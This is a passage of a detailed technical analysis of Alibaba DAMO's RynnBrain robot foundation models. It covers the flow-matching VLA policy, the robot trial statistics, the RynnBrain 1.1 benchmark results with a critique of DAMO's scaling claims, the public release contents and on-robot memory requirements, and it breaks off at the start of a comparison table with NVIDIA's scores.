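The model receives this mixture with the images and the instruction. It learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement.

On the robot there is no recording, so the model starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in n small steps. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, write each step as:

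A(τ + 1/n) = A(τ) + (1/n) × v(A(τ), o, τ)

Here v is the predicted direction and o is what the robot currently observes. Suppose the right movement for one joint is 10 degrees and the noise is −2. The direction is then 12, and in four steps the value goes from −2 to 1, 4, 7 and 10.

As with RynnBrain's coordinates, the method avoids averaging two good answers. If half the demonstrations go around a cup on the left and half on the right, some samples of starting noise lead to a path on the left and others to a path on the right.

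RynnBrain-VLA uses the same network to process the images and instruction and to do the flow matching, whereas some VLAs add a separate network for the actions. Dang and colleagues started from RynnBrain-2B because a small model responds quickly, and added only three simple layers. Two of them feed in the noisy actions and the value of τ, and the third converts the network's output into actions. The actions come last in the input, so the computer can process the images and text once and reuse the results in all n steps.

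### Thirty picks with a Franka arm

For the February version, DAMO staff steered a Franka arm by hand through six pick-and-place tasks with three objects. They then trained RynnBrain-2B on the recordings for 60,000 steps of 32 samples each.

In the trials, the arm had to pick up one specified object from several. The bread task and the bowl task each had four objects, mostly of the same kind, and a mixed task had six. DAMO ran ten trials per task, with a new arrangement and a randomly chosen target each time. The instruction marked the target with a box and a point in the first camera image.

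DAMO trained two other models for comparison. One was Qwen3-VL with the same design and data format. The other was pi-0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence that had already learned from many other robot recordings. These are the counts from all three tasks, with 95% intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples:

| Result in 30 trials | RynnBrain-VLA | Qwen3-VL, same recipe | pi-0.5 |
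|---|---|---|---|
| Touched the right object first | 29 | 30 | 17 |
| Picked up any object | 24 | 18 | 20 |
| Picked up the right object | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| Success rate | 77% | 60% | 47% |
| 95% interval | 59–88% | 42–75% | 30–64% |

The intervals for RynnBrain-VLA and Qwen3-VL overlap widely. If the two policies were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of five or more successes in about 27% of such experiments. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that reliably detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs of trials, in which both policies face the same situation. DAMO ran 30 trials per policy and found a 17-point difference. Results for single tasks are even less precise. With ten trials, the interval around a 50% success rate extends about 30 points in each direction, according to *RoboLab* (2026).

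The Qwen3-VL policy went to the right object every time, and all 12 of its failures were failures to pick the object up. Dang and colleagues write that RynnBrain-VLA locates objects more accurately than the Qwen3-VL policy, and they credit its pretraining on pointing tasks. If that pretraining helped, it helped the gripper close in the right place, since both policies had already found the object.

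The pi-0.5 policy picked up something in 20 trials, slightly more often than the Qwen3-VL policy, but it touched the right object first in only 17. Dang and colleagues attribute this to a weaker link between fine details in text and images. The input format may also have contributed, because they had to adapt pi-0.5 to accept the first image and the written coordinates.

### The planner and the controller together

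DAMO also combined RynnBrain-Plan and RynnBrain-VLA in one system on the Franka arm. Dang and colleagues show a series of pictures from one task and describe the performance as "robust", but they don't report how many times the system tried the task or how often it succeeded.

At the 77% success rate from the February picking trials, the chance of five successful picks in a row without retries would be roughly 26%. Mistakes in planning or in putting objects down would lower it further.

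For comparison, the team had Gemini write plans in words alone and pi-0.5 carry them out. They report that when there were several identical objects, this pair often grasped the wrong one or put it in the wrong place, and they conclude that the result "clearly demonstrates" the value of writing positions into the plan. Again they give no counts, and they changed the planner, the controller and the form of the plan all at once. The controller alone could explain many of the errors, since pi-0.5 often went to the wrong object in the picking trials even when its instruction included the coordinates. A better test would keep RynnBrain-Plan and RynnBrain-VLA and remove only the coordinates.

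### One list of 81 numbers for different robots

The July version has to control robots with different bodies. The Astribot S1 has two arms with grippers and can move its torso and head. The Tianji-Wuji system has two arms with five-fingered hands, and the Unitree G1 is a humanoid with three-fingered hands. DAMO gave them a shared action space, a list of 81 numbers in which each body part has a fixed place:

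| Body part | Places in the list | Astribot S1 | Tianji-Wuji | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm joints | 14 | 14 | 14 | – |
| Position and rotation of the arms' ends | 18 | – | – | – |
| Grippers | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Hands | 40 | – | 40 | 14 |
| Torso | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Head | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| **Total** | **81** | **23** | **54** | **14** |

A mask marks which of the model's output numbers each robot uses. For a recording from the Tianji-Wuji system, the training software calculates the error on 54 numbers and ignores the other 27, so the model isn't penalised for its outputs for a head the robot doesn't have. This allows a single training step to include recordings from all three robots.

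For the G1's body, the model outputs a separate code of 64 numbers that is not part of the common list of 81. A whole-body controller called SONIC turns this code and the 14 hand numbers into target positions for the joints. The G1's arm movements therefore do not use the 14 places in the list that the other two robots share.

The input also changed. In February, the instruction contained the target's coordinates, while the July example only asks the robot to pour wine into a glass and put the glass on the table. The July policy has to find the objects and track the steps itself, without a planner above it.

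### Thirty-two steps, renewed every five

Large models take time to produce a chunk of actions, so a robot that waits for each new chunk pauses between them. The robot can instead keep following the old chunk until the new one is ready, but the new one may not continue the same motion. For example, the old chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it, and the arm would jerk from one path to the other.

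Black and colleagues developed real-time chunking to prevent both problems, and DAMO uses it in the July version. The model predicts 32 steps at a time, but the software requests a new prediction after every five. The robot continues with the old chunk while the model computes the new one.

If a prediction takes as long as three steps, the robot carries out steps 6 to 8 of the old chunk before the new one is ready, so the new chunk has to agree with those steps. Steps past the end of the old chunk have nothing to match. The software gives steps 6 to 8 a weight of 1. From step 9 the weight falls gradually to 0, which lets the new chunk differ from the old one as the camera images change.

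As the model turns noise into movement, the software uses these weights to add a pull towards the old chunk to each predicted direction. Black and colleagues found that the method became unstable when the model used few steps, so the pull needed an upper limit. DAMO set the limit at 10. In the original tests with pi-0.5, the robot made the same movement 20% faster than when it waited for each chunk.

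DAMO's control software coordinates the predictions in a loop that runs 30 times a second. Another loop, running 200 times a second, fills in values between the model's steps and sends them to the motors. If one step lasts a thirtieth of a second, a chunk covers just over a second of movement and a new prediction starts six times a second. The model ran on one GeForce RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, in a workstation connected to the robot.

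### Petals, wine and spatulas

For the July comparison, DAMO chose three multi-stage tasks. In the first, the Astribot S1 had to sprinkle petals from a container and check whether the container was empty before going on. In the second, it had to pour wine into a glass. In the third, the Tianji-Wuji system had to pick up spatulas with its hands. DAMO collected demonstrations by remote control, trained the policies on them, and ran 20 trials per task with the objects in random starting positions. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every subtask.

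DAMO compared RynnBrain-VLA with a policy built on Qwen, with pi-0.5 and with NVIDIA's VLA, GR00T N1.7. RynnBrain-VLA itself appears twice, first as a separate policy for each task and then as one policy that learned all tasks and robots together. The table converts the percentages in *RynnBrain 1.1* into counts:

| Policy | Petals | Wine | Spatulas | Total of 60 | Success rate | 95% interval | Subtasks completed |
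|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based | 13 | 13 | 10 | 36 | 60.0% | 47–71% | 68.3% |
| pi-0.5 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 39 | 65.0% | 52–76% | 72.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15 | 13 | 16 | 44 | 73.3% | 61–83% | 83.3% |
| RynnBrain-VLA, one per task | 17 | 16 | 19 | 52 | 86.7% | 76–93% | 91.3% |
| RynnBrain-VLA, one for all | 17 | 19 | 19 | 55 | 91.7% | 82–96% | 94.1% |

RynnBrain-VLA succeeded 52 times and the Qwen-based policy 36. If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would occur in only about one experiment in 600. More than half of the gap comes from the spatula trials, where RynnBrain-VLA succeeded 19 times and the Qwen-based policy 10. On the two Astribot tasks alone, RynnBrain-VLA succeeded 33 times out of 40 and the Qwen-based policy 26, a gap that would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

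The share of completed subtasks shows where the Qwen-based policy failed. The spatula task has three subtasks, so 20 trials contain 60, and the policy completed 33 of them. Its ten successful trials account for 30, which leaves three for the ten failed trials, so in at least seven of those the robot completed no subtasks. *RynnBrain 1.1* credits RynnBrain-VLA with fewer failures in the intermediate stages, but on this task the Qwen-based policy mostly failed before reaching those stages. This resembles the February result, where the Qwen3-VL policy reached the right object but couldn't pick it up.

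RynnBrain-VLA's lead over GR00T N1.7 is less certain. Chance would produce a gap of 52 to 44 about 11% of the time.

*RynnBrain 1.1* also concludes that joint training improves performance, because the single policy for all tasks succeeded 55 times and the separate policies 52 times. But two equally good policies would differ by three or more successes in over half of such experiments. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that a difference of a few percentage points over a handful of real-robot trials rarely supports a conclusion, and this comparison is an example. The result is still useful to an engineer, since one policy replaced three with no visible loss in performance.

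On the Unitree G1, RynnBrain-VLA successfully pulled a chair in 18 of 20 trials (90%), and GR00T N1.7 did so in 15 of 20 (75%). Both used SONIC as the whole-body controller. If the two models were equally good at the task, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 40% of the time. DAMO did not report results for a Qwen-based policy on this task.

### Why the comparison with Qwen says most about RynnBrain

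RynnBrain-VLA, GR00T N1.7 and pi-0.5 differ in design, earlier training and action chunk length, and any of these could explain why one outperforms another. DAMO trained the Qwen-based policy with the same demonstrations, number of steps, learning rate, image size and chunk length as RynnBrain-VLA so that, as in the navigation comparison, the two would differ only in their starting model.

In its account of the trials, *RynnBrain 1.1* does not give the size of either starting model. The 122B model would not fit on the graphics card DAMO used, which leaves the 2B and 9B models. The comparison is fair only if the Qwen and RynnBrain models were the same size.

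Two studies in simulation give reason for caution. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL on various collections of embodied questions and turned each version into a robot policy. One collection, Robo2VLM, is also part of RynnBrain's training data. They also tested RoboBrain 2.0, which is based on the same Qwen model. None of these models controlled a simulated arm better than the original Qwen model, and most were slightly worse.

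In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that some kinds of training improved results slightly. They divided embodied questions into seven types and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on different combinations. The best combination was grounding and first-person understanding. With a flow-based design like pi-0's, it raised success from 91.8% to 95.8% on long single-arm tasks and from 51.7% to 53.5% on household tasks for a humanoid. An even mix of all seven types lowered the humanoid's score to 50.4%.

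DAMO's gains of 17 and 27 points are far larger. The type of data may partly explain this, since over a third of RynnBrain's pretraining samples require the model to give positions and many others come from first-person video. DAMO also trained RynnBrain on about 20 million samples, while Lin and colleagues used 800,000 for each combination. But DAMO updated all the model's weights, and Lin and colleagues found that this produced a worse starting point than training a small set of added weights.

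Differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues avoided flow matching in their study because its random starting noise made results vary so much that they would have needed many more trials. Success rates also changed a lot between versions of a policy saved late in training. Sixty trials can show that one set of trained policies is better than another, but DAMO would have to repeat the training to show how much of the difference comes from the starting model.

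RynnBrain-VLA beat its Qwen counterpart on all three tasks in February and all three in July, when the robots were different and the base model was newer. This repetition is the best evidence that the result did not come from a lucky training run. The consistency matters more than the size of the lead, which was only one or two successes on each February task. Alibaba DAMO Academy did not list RynnBrain-VLA for download in February or July, so outsiders who want to repeat the comparison have to train both starting models on their own recordings.

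### Familiar tasks and short trials

DAMO trained each policy on demonstrations of the same tasks used in its trials. The starting positions varied between trials, but DAMO did not report separate results for familiar and new rooms or objects. The results therefore don't show whether a robot that pours wine well at one table could also do so with a taller glass, with a different bottle or in a darker room.

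The trials were also separate attempts, while a working robot has to continue from whatever state its last attempt left. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that handles laboratory vials. It may complete a demonstration and still fail to deliver usable samples over a working day, for instance because a restart makes it repeat a transfer.

At the July success rate of 86.7%, a robot would fail about once every seven or eight attempts. If it spills the wine and can't clean up itself, someone has to clean the table and set out a new glass. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends reporting how often people had to help or reset the scene and how long the robot took. DAMO reports none of these for RynnBrain-VLA, so the trials can't show how much work the robot would save over a day.

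## RynnBrain 1.1: what larger models trained the same way gained

The largest RynnBrain 1.1 model, with 122 billion parameters, scores higher than the 2B version on all 13 tests that DAMO reports for both. The gains range from less than a point on trajectories to 28 points on MindCube. DAMO also concludes that general models get worse at some spatial reasoning as they grow, but this conclusion is based on Qwen3.5 scores lower than guessing would produce, and other published scores contradict it. On ERQA, the most varied of the tests, all three new models score lower than Qwen reports for their base models.

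### What changed in July 2026

DAMO replaced Qwen3-VL with Qwen3.5 and trained three sizes: 2B, 9B and 122B-A10B. The largest is a mixture of experts with about 10 billion parameters active per token, so it does roughly as much computation as the 9B model but stores more than 13 times as many parameters.

By default, Qwen3.5 writes out its reasoning before it answers. It also needs less computation for long inputs. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops it, 24 of the 32 layers in the 9B version use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. The other eight compare each token with every earlier one. This should reduce the computation needed for long videos, but DAMO has not tested whether the new models retain more information from them.

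DAMO trained the small and medium models with the same learning rates and number of samples per step as in February, and used the medium model's settings for the 122B model. It added training data on trajectories, planning and reading text, along with reasoning examples in the style of Qwen3.5's thinking mode. Only the 2B and 9B models received the new 3D data, so the three sizes were not trained identically.

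### Boxes in metres

The 2B and 9B models can estimate an object's distance from a single colour picture, which the first generation left to a depth camera or other software. They output a 3D box as nine numbers, three each for its centre, size and rotation, in metres and radians measured relative to the camera. The software converts each value to a whole number so that the model can write the box as text, as it does with points.

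The user also has to supply the camera's intrinsics, the values that describe how it projects a scene onto the picture. One of them is the focal length in pixels, which links an object's size to its distance:

width in metres = width in pixels × distance ÷ focal length

If a camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, an object that appears 120 pixels wide could be 0.4 metres wide and two metres away, or 0.8 metres wide and four metres away. The model has to use other clues to choose between the two, such as how large microwaves usually are. A doll's-house chair on a bare table could easily mislead it.

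DAMO combined two kinds of 3D examples. About a million pictures came from WildDet3D, a collection in which software had estimated 3D boxes from ordinary 2D labels. These pictures cover some 12,000 kinds of objects, but the boxes contain errors. Another 1.85 million pictures came from computer-generated scenes where the exact position of every object is known, though they show only 928 different objects.

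*RynnBrain 1.1* gives these results on SUN RGB-D, a test with indoor scenes:

| Model | AP@15 |
|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER | 48.3 |
| RynnBrain 1.1-9B | 41.1 |
| RynnBrain 1.1-2B | 34.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 32.5 |

AP, or average precision, combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. The 15 means that a box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box is at least 15%, measured by volume. This is a loose standard. A box 40 centimetres wide that is 28 centimetres too far to one side still counts as correct, because the two boxes share 12 of the 68 centimetres they cover together, or 18%. The scores show that the model can tell roughly where a chair is, but a gripper needs much more precision.

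The base models could already output 3D boxes. A copy of Qwen's model page lists scores of 28.7 and 25.6 for Qwen3.5-2B on SUN RGB-D, probably with and without thinking. If Qwen and DAMO used the same measure, DAMO's training added six to nine points to the 2B model's score.

On WildDet3D-Bench, the 9B model scores 23.4, slightly above the 22.6 of a specialised 3D detector. DAMO trained its model on data from the same project, so this lead is weak evidence of how it would do on other pictures.

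### A contact point in place of a rectangle

DAMO dropped the four-cornered grasp rectangle because comparing it with one reference rectangle can reject a good grasp, even when both rectangles describe the same grasp. Suppose the model and the reference agree on the centre, the angle and a width of 100 pixels, but one rectangle is 20 pixels high and the other 50. They overlap by only 2,000 ÷ 5,000, or 40%, although the gripper would close in the same place.

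The format also made the model write eight numbers for the four corners, when five are enough to define a tilted rectangle (the centre's two coordinates, a width, a height and an angle). The model had to keep the eight numbers consistent, or the corners would not form a rectangle.

RynnBrain 1.1 instead outputs three numbers: the two coordinates of the point midway between the gripper's fingers, and the angle of the line connecting the fingers. The controller has to work out the depth, the direction of approach, how far to open the gripper and how to avoid collisions.

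DAMO made 2.6 million training samples for this, largely by converting grasps from simulators into labeled pictures. For each grasp, its software chose a camera view that showed the whole object and the place to grip it. In a random view, the object might hide the correct point, and the model would learn to guess.

The new format solves the problem of rectangle size, but each label still marks only one of several grasps that would work. *RynnBrain 1.1* says that measuring the distance to a single labelled point would penalise other valid grasps, and it gives no score for contact points. Instead, it shows examples in which the 9B model picks the handle of a mug and changes its answer when the mug is upside down. DAMO could have measured the new format's benefit by having the same arm try grasps from both formats on the same objects. The July robot trials don't isolate that benefit either,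 because DAMO did not train a version without the contact points or the 3D data.

### Scores at three sizes

The last column gives the best score among the large and proprietary models in DAMO's July comparison. EmbSpatial, which was not among the February tests, consists of questions about how objects are arranged in first-person pictures.

| Test | 2B | 9B | 122B | Best other large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
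| VSI-Bench | 72.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 68.3 (HY-Embodied 0.5) |
| MMSI | 40.5 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 49.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| MindCube | 61.7 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 70.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 58.5 | 67.2 | 79.1 | 69.3 (Qwen3.5-122B) |
| ERQA | 42.3 | 47.5 | 54.3 | 70.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| RoboSpatial | 62.1 | 69.1 | 70.3 | 72.4 (RoboBrain 2.0-32B) |
| EmbSpatial | 73.9 | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.8 (Cosmos 3 Super) |
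| RynnBrain-Object | 74.6 | 75.9 | 77.0 | 58.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| RynnBrain-Spatial | 63.8 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 43.3 (GPT-5.4) |
| RynnBrain-Grounding | 84.1 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 74.4 (Cosmos 3 Super) |
| RynnBrain-Area | 57.2 | 59.6 | 60.7 | 61.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| RynnBrain-Affordance | 90.2 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.3 (Pelican-VL-72B) |
| RynnBrain-Trajectory | 68.8 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 72.8 (GPT-5.4) |

Size made little difference on VSI-Bench, where a model with 61 times as many parameters scored two points higher. Scores on DAMO's own tests also changed by only a few points. Most of the improvement on MindCube came between the 2B and 9B models, while RefSpatial-Bench scores kept rising, with a 12-point gain between the two largest models.

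2B models can also score well on MindCube, so the jump there doesn't mean they are too small for it. *GeoReader* (2026) trained the older Qwen3-VL-2B with information about the 3D layout of scenes. The model scored 77.0 or 86.5 on MindCube-Tiny, a subset of 1,050 questions, depending on where that information came from. The higher score is about the same as RynnBrain 1.1-9B's on MindCube.

RynnBrain 1.1 scores lower than the previous generation on some benchmarks. The 9B model scores 69.1 on RoboSpatial, four points below the old 8B model. Its pointing score rose by almost ten points, but its score on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations fell from 80.0 to 68.0. The 2B model also scores lower than its predecessor on RoboSpatial and EmbSpatial. One of its RoboSpatial scores must be wrong, because the overall score of 62.1 is higher than both of its parts, 59.6 and 60.4.

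### Better pointing, weaker general reasoning

The table compares RynnBrain 1.1 with its base model at each size on RefSpatial-Bench and ERQA, using Qwen's own scores for the base models. Where Qwen lists two scores for the 2B model, the table uses the higher one.

| Test | Model | 2B | 9B | 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefSpatial-Bench | RynnBrain 1.1 | 58.5 | 67.2 | 79.1 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | Qwen3.5 | 32.9 | 58.5 | 69.3 |
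| RefSpatial-Bench | **Difference** | **+25.6** | **+8.7** | **+9.8** |
| ERQA | RynnBrain 1.1 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 54.3 |
| ERQA | Qwen3.5 | 43.8 | 55.5 | 62.0 |
| ERQA | **Difference** | **−1.5** | **−8.0** | **−7.7** |

On pointing, embodied pretraining helped the smallest model most. From 9B to 122B, RynnBrain's base model, Qwen3.5, improved almost as much as RynnBrain did, so most of RynnBrain's gain between those sizes probably came from the base model.

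On ERQA, the 122B model answers 31 fewer of the 400 questions correctly than its base model. Part of this gap may arise because Qwen's higher scores probably include thinking, while DAMO's sample code for RynnBrain 1.1 switches thinking off. DAMO lists a score of 41.5 from its own run of the 9B base model, and RynnBrain's 9B model scores six points above that but eight below Qwen's figure. Plain Qwen3.5 may therefore work better for questions like those in ERQA when the robot can wait for a reasoned answer, while RynnBrain may work better when the robot needs a position.

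The same problem affects DAMO's RefSpatial-Bench score for the 9B base model, which it lists as 37.3, while Qwen reports 58.5. Measured from DAMO's score, embodied pretraining seems to have added 30 points, more than three times the gain measured from Qwen's.

### Do general models get worse as they grow?

*RynnBrain 1.1* divides the tests into three groups and compares how the performance of RynnBrain and Qwen3.5 changes with model size. For "reasoning-intensive cognition", it reports that RynnBrain improved by 38.6% from 2B to 122B parameters, while Qwen3.5 fell by 39.2%. It concludes that size helps with such tasks only after embodied training. One explanation it offers is that larger models rely more on what they learned from language and override weak visual evidence.

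The percentages match the average of just two tests, MMSI and MindCube:

RynnBrain 1.1: (40.5 + 61.7) ÷ 2 = 51.1, rising to (52.0 + 89.6) ÷ 2 = 70.8

Qwen3.5: (28.3 + 37.5) ÷ 2 = 32.9, falling to (9.2 + 30.8) ÷ 2 = 20.0

In DAMO's own tables, Qwen3.5's score on VSI-Bench, another test of spatial reasoning, rises with model size rather than declining, from 44.1 at 2B to 61.0 at 9B and 66.6 at 122B.

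The MMSI scores fall from 28.3 to 13.4 to 9.2. *MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,000 questions with four options each, so guessing every answer would score 25% on average, and between about 22% and 28% in 95% of runs. To get 9.2%, a model would have to systematically avoid the right answer, or the scoring program would have to fail to detect most of the model's answers.

Reliance on language does not explain such a low score, because GPT-4o still scored between 22% and 23% when Yang and colleagues gave it the questions without the pictures.

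Missing answers are a more likely explanation for the 9.2% score. Qwen recommends allowing Qwen3.5 32,768 tokens of output for most questions, while Yang and colleagues limited models to 2,048 in their own tests. DAMO does not state its limit. If it was short, the software could have cut the model off while it was still reasoning, before it had named an option. If 40% of the answers the program could read were right, a score of 9.2% would mean it could read only 23% of all the answers.

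This could also explain why the score falls with size. DAMO's ERQA and RefSpatial-Bench scores for Qwen3.5-2B match the lower ones Qwen lists, so the 2B model probably answered directly. If the larger models ran in their default thinking mode, only they would have run out of space.

Other researchers' scores support this explanation. The model page for SpatialAxiom, a spatial reasoning model that Lou, Chen and colleagues released in July 2026, lists scores for two sizes of Qwen3.5. *SpatialOPSD* (2026) tested the 9B model with written reasoning, and *Spatial Harness* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the 27B model. *GeoReader* covers the smaller models.

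| Qwen3.5 model | MMSI, DAMO | MMSI, elsewhere | MindCube, DAMO | MindCube, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | – | – | – | 33.6 |
| 2B | 28.3 | – | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| 4B | – | – | – | 47.8 |
| 9B | 13.4 | 38.7 | 33.1 | 48.3 and 57.6 |
| 27B | – | – | – | 52.7 |
| 35B-A3B | – | 41.9 | – | 63.5 |
| 122B-A10B | 9.2 | – | 30.8 | – |

DAMO's MindCube score for the 2B model agrees with the one from *GeoReader*, but its scores for the 9B model are far below those from other studies. In each study that tested more than one size, the larger models did better. With SpatialAxiom's figures for the 9B model, RynnBrain's lead on the two tests averages 19 points, about the same as its 18-point lead at 2B, but with DAMO's figures it appears to be 44 points.

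None of these studies tested the 122B model, so a decline at that size remains possible. An easy check would be to run the model on MMSI with enough output length to finish its reasoning and count how many replies contain an answer.

Some of the proprietary models in the July comparison seem to have had similar trouble. DAMO reports MindCube scores of 10.4 for GPT-5.4 and 21.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MindCube, puts the score for guessing at 32.35, well above both. GPT-5.4's predecessor, GPT-5.2, scored 61.7 in DAMO's February tables. Cao and colleagues measured 44.25 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and SpatialAxiom's table lists the newer GPT-5.5 at 65.5.

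Different settings alone normally change a score much less. DAMO lists 70.8 for Gemini 3 Pro on MindCube, while *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports 63.9 on the smaller version of the test.

DAMO's claim that embodied training is a "prerequisite" for this kind of reasoning is also too strong. Cao and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-27B from 52.7 to 71.1 on MindCube without training it further, using software that places the objects in a physics simulator, where the model can turn the camera and measure distances. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 77.6 in SpatialAxiom's table. Training on spatial questions still gives the highest scores, and it works in small models too.

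DAMO's conclusion about localisation holds up better. It found that the largest base model, Qwen3.5-122B, does worse than the smallest RynnBrain 1.1 model, the 2B. This is true on average, but only because the average includes DAMO's own benchmark, whose notation RynnBrain learned in training. On RefSpatial-Bench, Qwen3.5-122B scores 69.3 and the 2B model 58.5, and on the pointing part of RoboSpatial the two are nearly equal.

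### The rivals since February

NVIDIA followed Cosmos-Reason2 with Cosmos 3, a family of world models in three sizes called Edge, Nano and Super. Tencent's robotics laboratory entered the field with HY-Embodied 0.5. DAMO again used Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 model, to represent Google. SpatialAxiom-9B starts from the same base model as RynnBrain 1.1-9B.

| Test | RynnBrain 1.1-122B | Cosmos 3 Super | HY-Embodied 0.5 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | SpatialAxiom-9B |
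|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 75.0 | 60.9 | 68.3 | 45.8 | 70.2 |
| MMSI | 52.0 | 41.8 | 39.2 | – | 51.8 |
| MindCube | 89.6 | 40.2 | 69.2 | 54.7 | 92.5 |
| EmbSpatial | 83.7 | 83.8 | – | 78.4 | 85.1 |
| ERQA | 54.3 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 54.8 | – |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 79.1 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 48.5 | – |

RynnBrain clearly leads Cosmos 3 Super on four of the six tests, but by only three points on ERQA. The smaller Cosmos 3 models are even closer on ERQA, with Edge trailing RynnBrain 1.1-2B by 0.3 points and Nano trailing the 9B model by 1.5. HY-Embodied 0.5 beats RynnBrain by eight points on ERQA but scores lower on the other four tests for which DAMO lists its score. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 leads RynnBrain only on ERQA, by half a point, or two questions.

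SpatialAxiom-9B is the closest competitor in spatial reasoning. It beats RynnBrain's 122B model on MindCube and EmbSpatial and nearly ties with it on MMSI. It beats RynnBrain 1.1-9B on all three and loses to it only on VSI-Bench. The larger SpatialAxiom model, with 35 billion parameters and 3 billion active, scores slightly lower than the 9B version on MindCube and MMSI.

RynnBrain leads on MMSI with 52.0, a little over half of the 97% that Yang and colleagues measured for people. Its clearest advantage is in pointing. On RefSpatial-Bench, it scores almost ten points higher than its own base model, Qwen3.5-122B, which is four points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

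## What outsiders can run, and what they have tested

Anyone can download most of the RynnBrain models and run DAMO's benchmark on them. The release mainly lacks RynnBrain-VLA and the training data that DAMO labelled itself. In the broadest outside test, NVIDIA confirmed that RynnBrain-8B answers spatial questions better than Qwen3-VL-8B, but it measured smaller gains than DAMO did, and none on RefSpatial-Bench. No published test shows whether RynnBrain avoids dangerous actions, and two of its base models did badly on such tests.

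### What the release contains

| Item | Public | Details |
|---|---|---|
| General models, first generation | Yes | 2B, 4B, 8B and 30B-A3B |
| CoP, Nav and Plan | Yes | 8B, with Plan also at 30B-A3B |
| RynnBrain 1.1 | Yes | 2B, 9B and 122B-A10B |
| RynnBrain-VLA | No | Missing from both generations |
| Training and inference code | Yes | RynnScale covers pretraining and evaluation |
| Example notebooks | Yes | Eight for RynnBrain 1.1 |
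| RynnBrain-Bench | Yes | NVIDIA has run all six tests |
| DAMO's own training data | Not listed | About 4.6 million samples |

Dang and colleagues do not list training data among their releases. On 23 July 2026, Hugging Face's page for *RynnBrain 1.1* linked to three models and no datasets. Outsiders could collect most of the other 15 million samples from existing collections, but could not repeat DAMO's pretraining exactly. Without DAMO's own videos, they also can't check whether rooms from RynnBrain-Bench appear in the training data.

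Alibaba DAMO Academy's notebooks cover spatial questions, objects, boxes, areas, affordance points and trajectories, and the last two notebooks demonstrate the new contact points and 3D boxes. The two generations of models require different versions (4.57.1 and 5.2.0) of Transformers, the software library that loads them, so an engineer comparing the generations has to install both versions.

The Apache 2.0 licence also lets a robot maker sell a retrained RynnBrain in a closed-source product without publishing the new weights, though it has to mark the files it changed. The licence grants rights to the contributors' relevant patents, but DAMO gives no warranty that the model works.

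Few usage figures are available for the models. The page for RynnBrain 1.1-9B showed 32 downloads on 17 July 2026, a day after its release. Dang and colleagues' GitHub repository had 768 stars on 27 May, 26 of them from the previous 30 days. Users had reported one issue in that period, and the repository's introduction listed no known bugs or limitations.

### Memory on the robot

At 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB for its weights. Storing the weights less precisely saves memory but can lower accuracy.

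| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 4 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB |
| 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 9B | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 30B-A3B | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 122B-A10B | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |

The input also takes up memory, as much as several gigabytes for a long video. The RTX 4090 graphics card used in DAMO's July robot trials has 24 GB. It can hold the 8B or 9B model at 16 bits, but the 30B model only at about 4 bits. NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to fit inside a robot, has up to 64 GB. At 16 bits, the 30B model's weights would fill nearly all of that, leaving little for camera input and other software. The 122B model is best run on a server.

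In a mixture of experts, a small router in each layer sends every token to only a few "experts", which are separate blocks of weights. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may be routed to different experts.

30B-A3B's design can still make a robot respond faster. The computer has to read the active weights from memory for each token it generates. At 16 bits, those weights take up about 16 GB for the 8B model and 6 GB for 30B-A3B. The Orin reads roughly 200 GB per second, which limits the 8B model to about 12 tokens per second and 30B-A3B to about 33. A 50-token plan step would therefore take at least four seconds with the 8B model and one and a half with 30B-A3B, plus the time to process the images.

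A robot can also send its images to another computer. Featherless offers RynnBrain-8B as an online service at 8-bit precision, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. This removes the memory problem, but the robot depends on its network connection for every new step.

### NVIDIA's scores for RynnBrain

For *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA ran RynnBrain-8B and RynnBrain-2B on 48 benchmarks beside Qwen3-VL models of the same sizes. It used one evaluation program, VLMEvalKit, for all of them. NVIDIA is a competitor, but it had no obvious reason to favour Qwen3-VL over RynnBrain, so its comparison of those two is a useful check on DAMO's. Eleven of the tests also appear in DAMO's February report:

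| Test | RynnBrain-8B, DAMO | RynnBrain-8B, NVIDIA | Gain over Qwen3-VL-8B, DAMO | Gain over Qwen3-VL-8B, NVIDIA |
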